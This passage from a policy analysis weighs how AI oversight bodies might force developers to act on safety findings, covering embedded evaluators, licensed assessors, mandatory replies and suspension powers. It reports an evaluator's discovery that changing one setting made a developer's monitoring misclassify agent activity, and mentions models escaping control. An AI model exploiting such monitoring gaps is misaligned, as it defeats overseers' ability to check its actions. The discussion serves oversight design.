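A written reply helped at Los Alamos, where the Board could compare each restart with seven written commitments. The same laboratory had earlier replied in writing that an accidental chain reaction was not credible, which achieved nothing. The later reply probably helped because it listed actions that an overseer could check. The aviation record shows that some recipients will act even when they have no duty to reply, though nobody knows how many.

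The effect of a referral depends on whether the operator expects the other body to act. The operators at Centralia and Fukushima seem not to have expected this, so q was close to zero whatever the law allowed. The FAA, by contrast, changed its procedures at Las Vegas after NASA's warning. The suspension of Fable 5 probably raised q for every American developer, because it showed that officials would use a power nobody had expected them to use.

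Protecting people who report problems helps an institute learn more, as the aviation reports suggest, but it does not make anyone pay for repairs. The same protection could benefit outside researchers as well as a developer's own engineers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing access, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

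A duty to disclose had mixed results in the chemical industry. DuPont violated it by withholding information about PFOA, and the EPA seems not to have read the reports on GenX. Such a duty needs both a penalty that outweighs the advantage of staying silent and a reader who can act on the report.

These conditions can partly replace one another. A fix that demands little of the operator may need none of the others, while one that demands a lot seems to need both enough time and somebody the operator fears. No company or laboratory in the eight cases gave up something valuable after a disclosure unless it faced an outsider who could do it serious harm, if 3M's likely plaintiffs count as such an outsider.

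### Escalation from embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) examines how these evaluators should handle serious findings. In METR's pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator discovered that changing one software setting made the company's monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be checked. METR thought outsiders would have struggled to find this flaw without knowing the company's systems. Another bug had left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

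Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to escalate a finding:

| Who hears of a serious finding | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Easiest for a developer to accept | It may never reach anyone senior |
| A named safety executive | One person is accountable for the response | That person may play it down or lack authority |
| The board or a similar body | A second chance if managers do nothing | Works only if the body is independent and can compel action |
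| A government body | May have power to investigate or require a fix | May deter developers from taking part |

One proposal is to start with the safety executive and the board, and later add a government body for exceptional cases. It does not specify which findings should trigger each step. This omission will matter a great deal in practice because a developer and an evaluator will often disagree about whether a concern is serious or still unresolved.

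Their main worry about government escalation matches the model. A developer that hosts evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a competitor avoids by not hosting them. Sharing information with outsiders can also expose it in court, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. They discuss one remedy, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still tells the public that the assessment took place. The clause would lower q, which would attract more hosts but also make a costly fix less likely.

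An investigation at OpenAI shows how the terms of access affect what evaluators can learn and publish. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the company agreed to extra visits. The investigators could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to control the text, with developers allowed only to remove sensitive details.

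Resident inspectors are normal in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant. But the Commission can order a shutdown, so the comparison supports giving evaluators access more than it supports relying on a company's board. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host evaluators, which makes escalation to the board a realistic first step. Escalation to government would probably work better under a law that binds every large developer, because no developer could then gain an advantage by staying out.

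### Independent assessors

Several American laws and bills rely on licensed private assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys them as of October 2026. California's SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five assessors. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers, under SB 315, to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months.

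The survey also proposes a procedure for handling bad findings. The assessor describes the problem and what evidence would show it was resolved. The company documents what it has done or why it disagrees, and the assessor tests again. Unresolved problems stay on the record, and the relevant regulator can see the full report when the company needs to correct something. If a company withholds information, the assessor can report that the evidence was insufficient instead of passing the company. This procedure would supply several of the missing conditions, including a recorded reply from the company and a referral to the regulator.

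Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have backed the audits with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have given $300 million over three years to the US centre, which would have overseen the system. At the maximum rate, the fine for a single violation would match the extra $25 million cost of sharing in the example in 25 days. The audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

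Critics doubt that private assessors can stay independent. The pool of qualified people is small, and many share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the staff they would assess. Developers often pay for outside evaluations, so *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that a separate fund pay the assessors instead. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, cooling-off periods for people changing jobs, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and they think audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the developer are not yet feasible.

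In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as one alternative. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess and already have secure buildings and technical staff, though Liu concedes that another reviewer would add time and expense. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the American AI Security Act, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. Liu's plan would address much of the concern about clearances, but it is uncertain whether the centres have enough capacity.

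Connecticut's pilot raises a different problem. A company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which presumably helps its defense. This is a useful incentive to take part, but it also reduces the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear. If s falls by half in the example, psH drops from 5 to 2.5, and the developer has even less reason to fix anything the assessor missed.

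### Required replies

A duty to reply could work alongside any of the existing arrangements. When an institute sent a developer a serious finding, the developer would have to state in writing whether it accepted the finding, what it would do and by when. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar rule for embedded assessments, under which developers would publish which recommendations they adopt, with a timetable and progress reports, and give reasons for any they decline.

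The Energy Secretary's 45-day deadline would be too long for a developer weeks away from a launch. A workable rule might require a first reply within days and a fuller one before launch, with extra time for findings that arrive late. Anthropic fixed a flaw within 24 hours, which suggests that a short deadline is realistic for simple flaws, though a redesign takes longer.

Developers can reasonably object that detailed replies would reveal weaknesses to attackers and occupy staff who could be fixing them. Replying confidentially, with a public note that the problem is open or closed, would avoid most of the security risk. Requiring replies only for findings above an agreed level of seriousness would reduce the workload.

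Some companies will certainly write empty replies. A reply is useful only if it commits the developer to something the institute can test later, and if the institute has the staff and access to do so. Even then, a reply raises q only if someone with power might read it. In the example, a duty to reply that raised q from 0.05 to 0.2 would still leave the flaw in place. A duty to reply is therefore a good way to get neglected, affordable repairs made, but it does little to delay a valuable launch.

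The UK institute could ask for a duty to respond to its findings in its next agreements with developers, without new legislation. A developer could refuse, but it would find it awkward to explain why it wanted the institute's help but would not promise to respond.

### Suspension power

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released a report recommending that California be able to order the immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure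 that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The state would need legislation to adopt these proposals.

The proposal would also cover a developer's internal use. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would need tested plans for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access. They would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The state's report describes stopping a model already running on outside servers as difficult, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. This is one reason to prefer a power to delay a release, which applies while the developer still controls every copy.

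CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a much narrower power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

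Even then, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would override some state rules on disclosure and audits. It would presumably rule out another order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would authorize the government to halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

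A judge would guard against the political misuse that many people suspected in the Fable case, and would make officials produce evidence. The word "imminent", which appears in both California's and Anthropic's proposals, is a more serious problem. In 1952 Congress let inspectors evacuate American coal mines only when a disaster was imminent, and later studies found that the law had little effect. TEPCO's estimate rested on a forecast of about a 20% chance in 30 years across a whole ocean trench, which few judges would call imminent. Dangerous capabilities in new models usually raise the same problem, because nobody can say when someone will misuse them.

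A broader power could let officials delay nearly any model by citing some known weakness. The American AI Security Act limits the delay by letting a developer go ahead if the government's review runs late. But an administration could then defeat the review by understaffing it, much as empty seats have weakened the nuclear safety board.

The other common objection is that developers would stop sharing if institutes could suspend deployment. In the model, developers do need a much larger incentive to volunteer, although the delays over European access to Mythos are only weak evidence that this has happened. A law that requires access largely avoids the problem. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill that would make release conditional on tests at the Energy Department and give the government code and model weights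 on request. However, a law can compel a company to hand over a model more easily than it can compel engineers to point out its weaknesses. The best arrangement is probably to leave suspension to a separate body and let the institute refer only serious, reproduced findings that a developer has declined to address.

Such a law may now have a better chance of passing. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what Congress will do and that the states may move faster.
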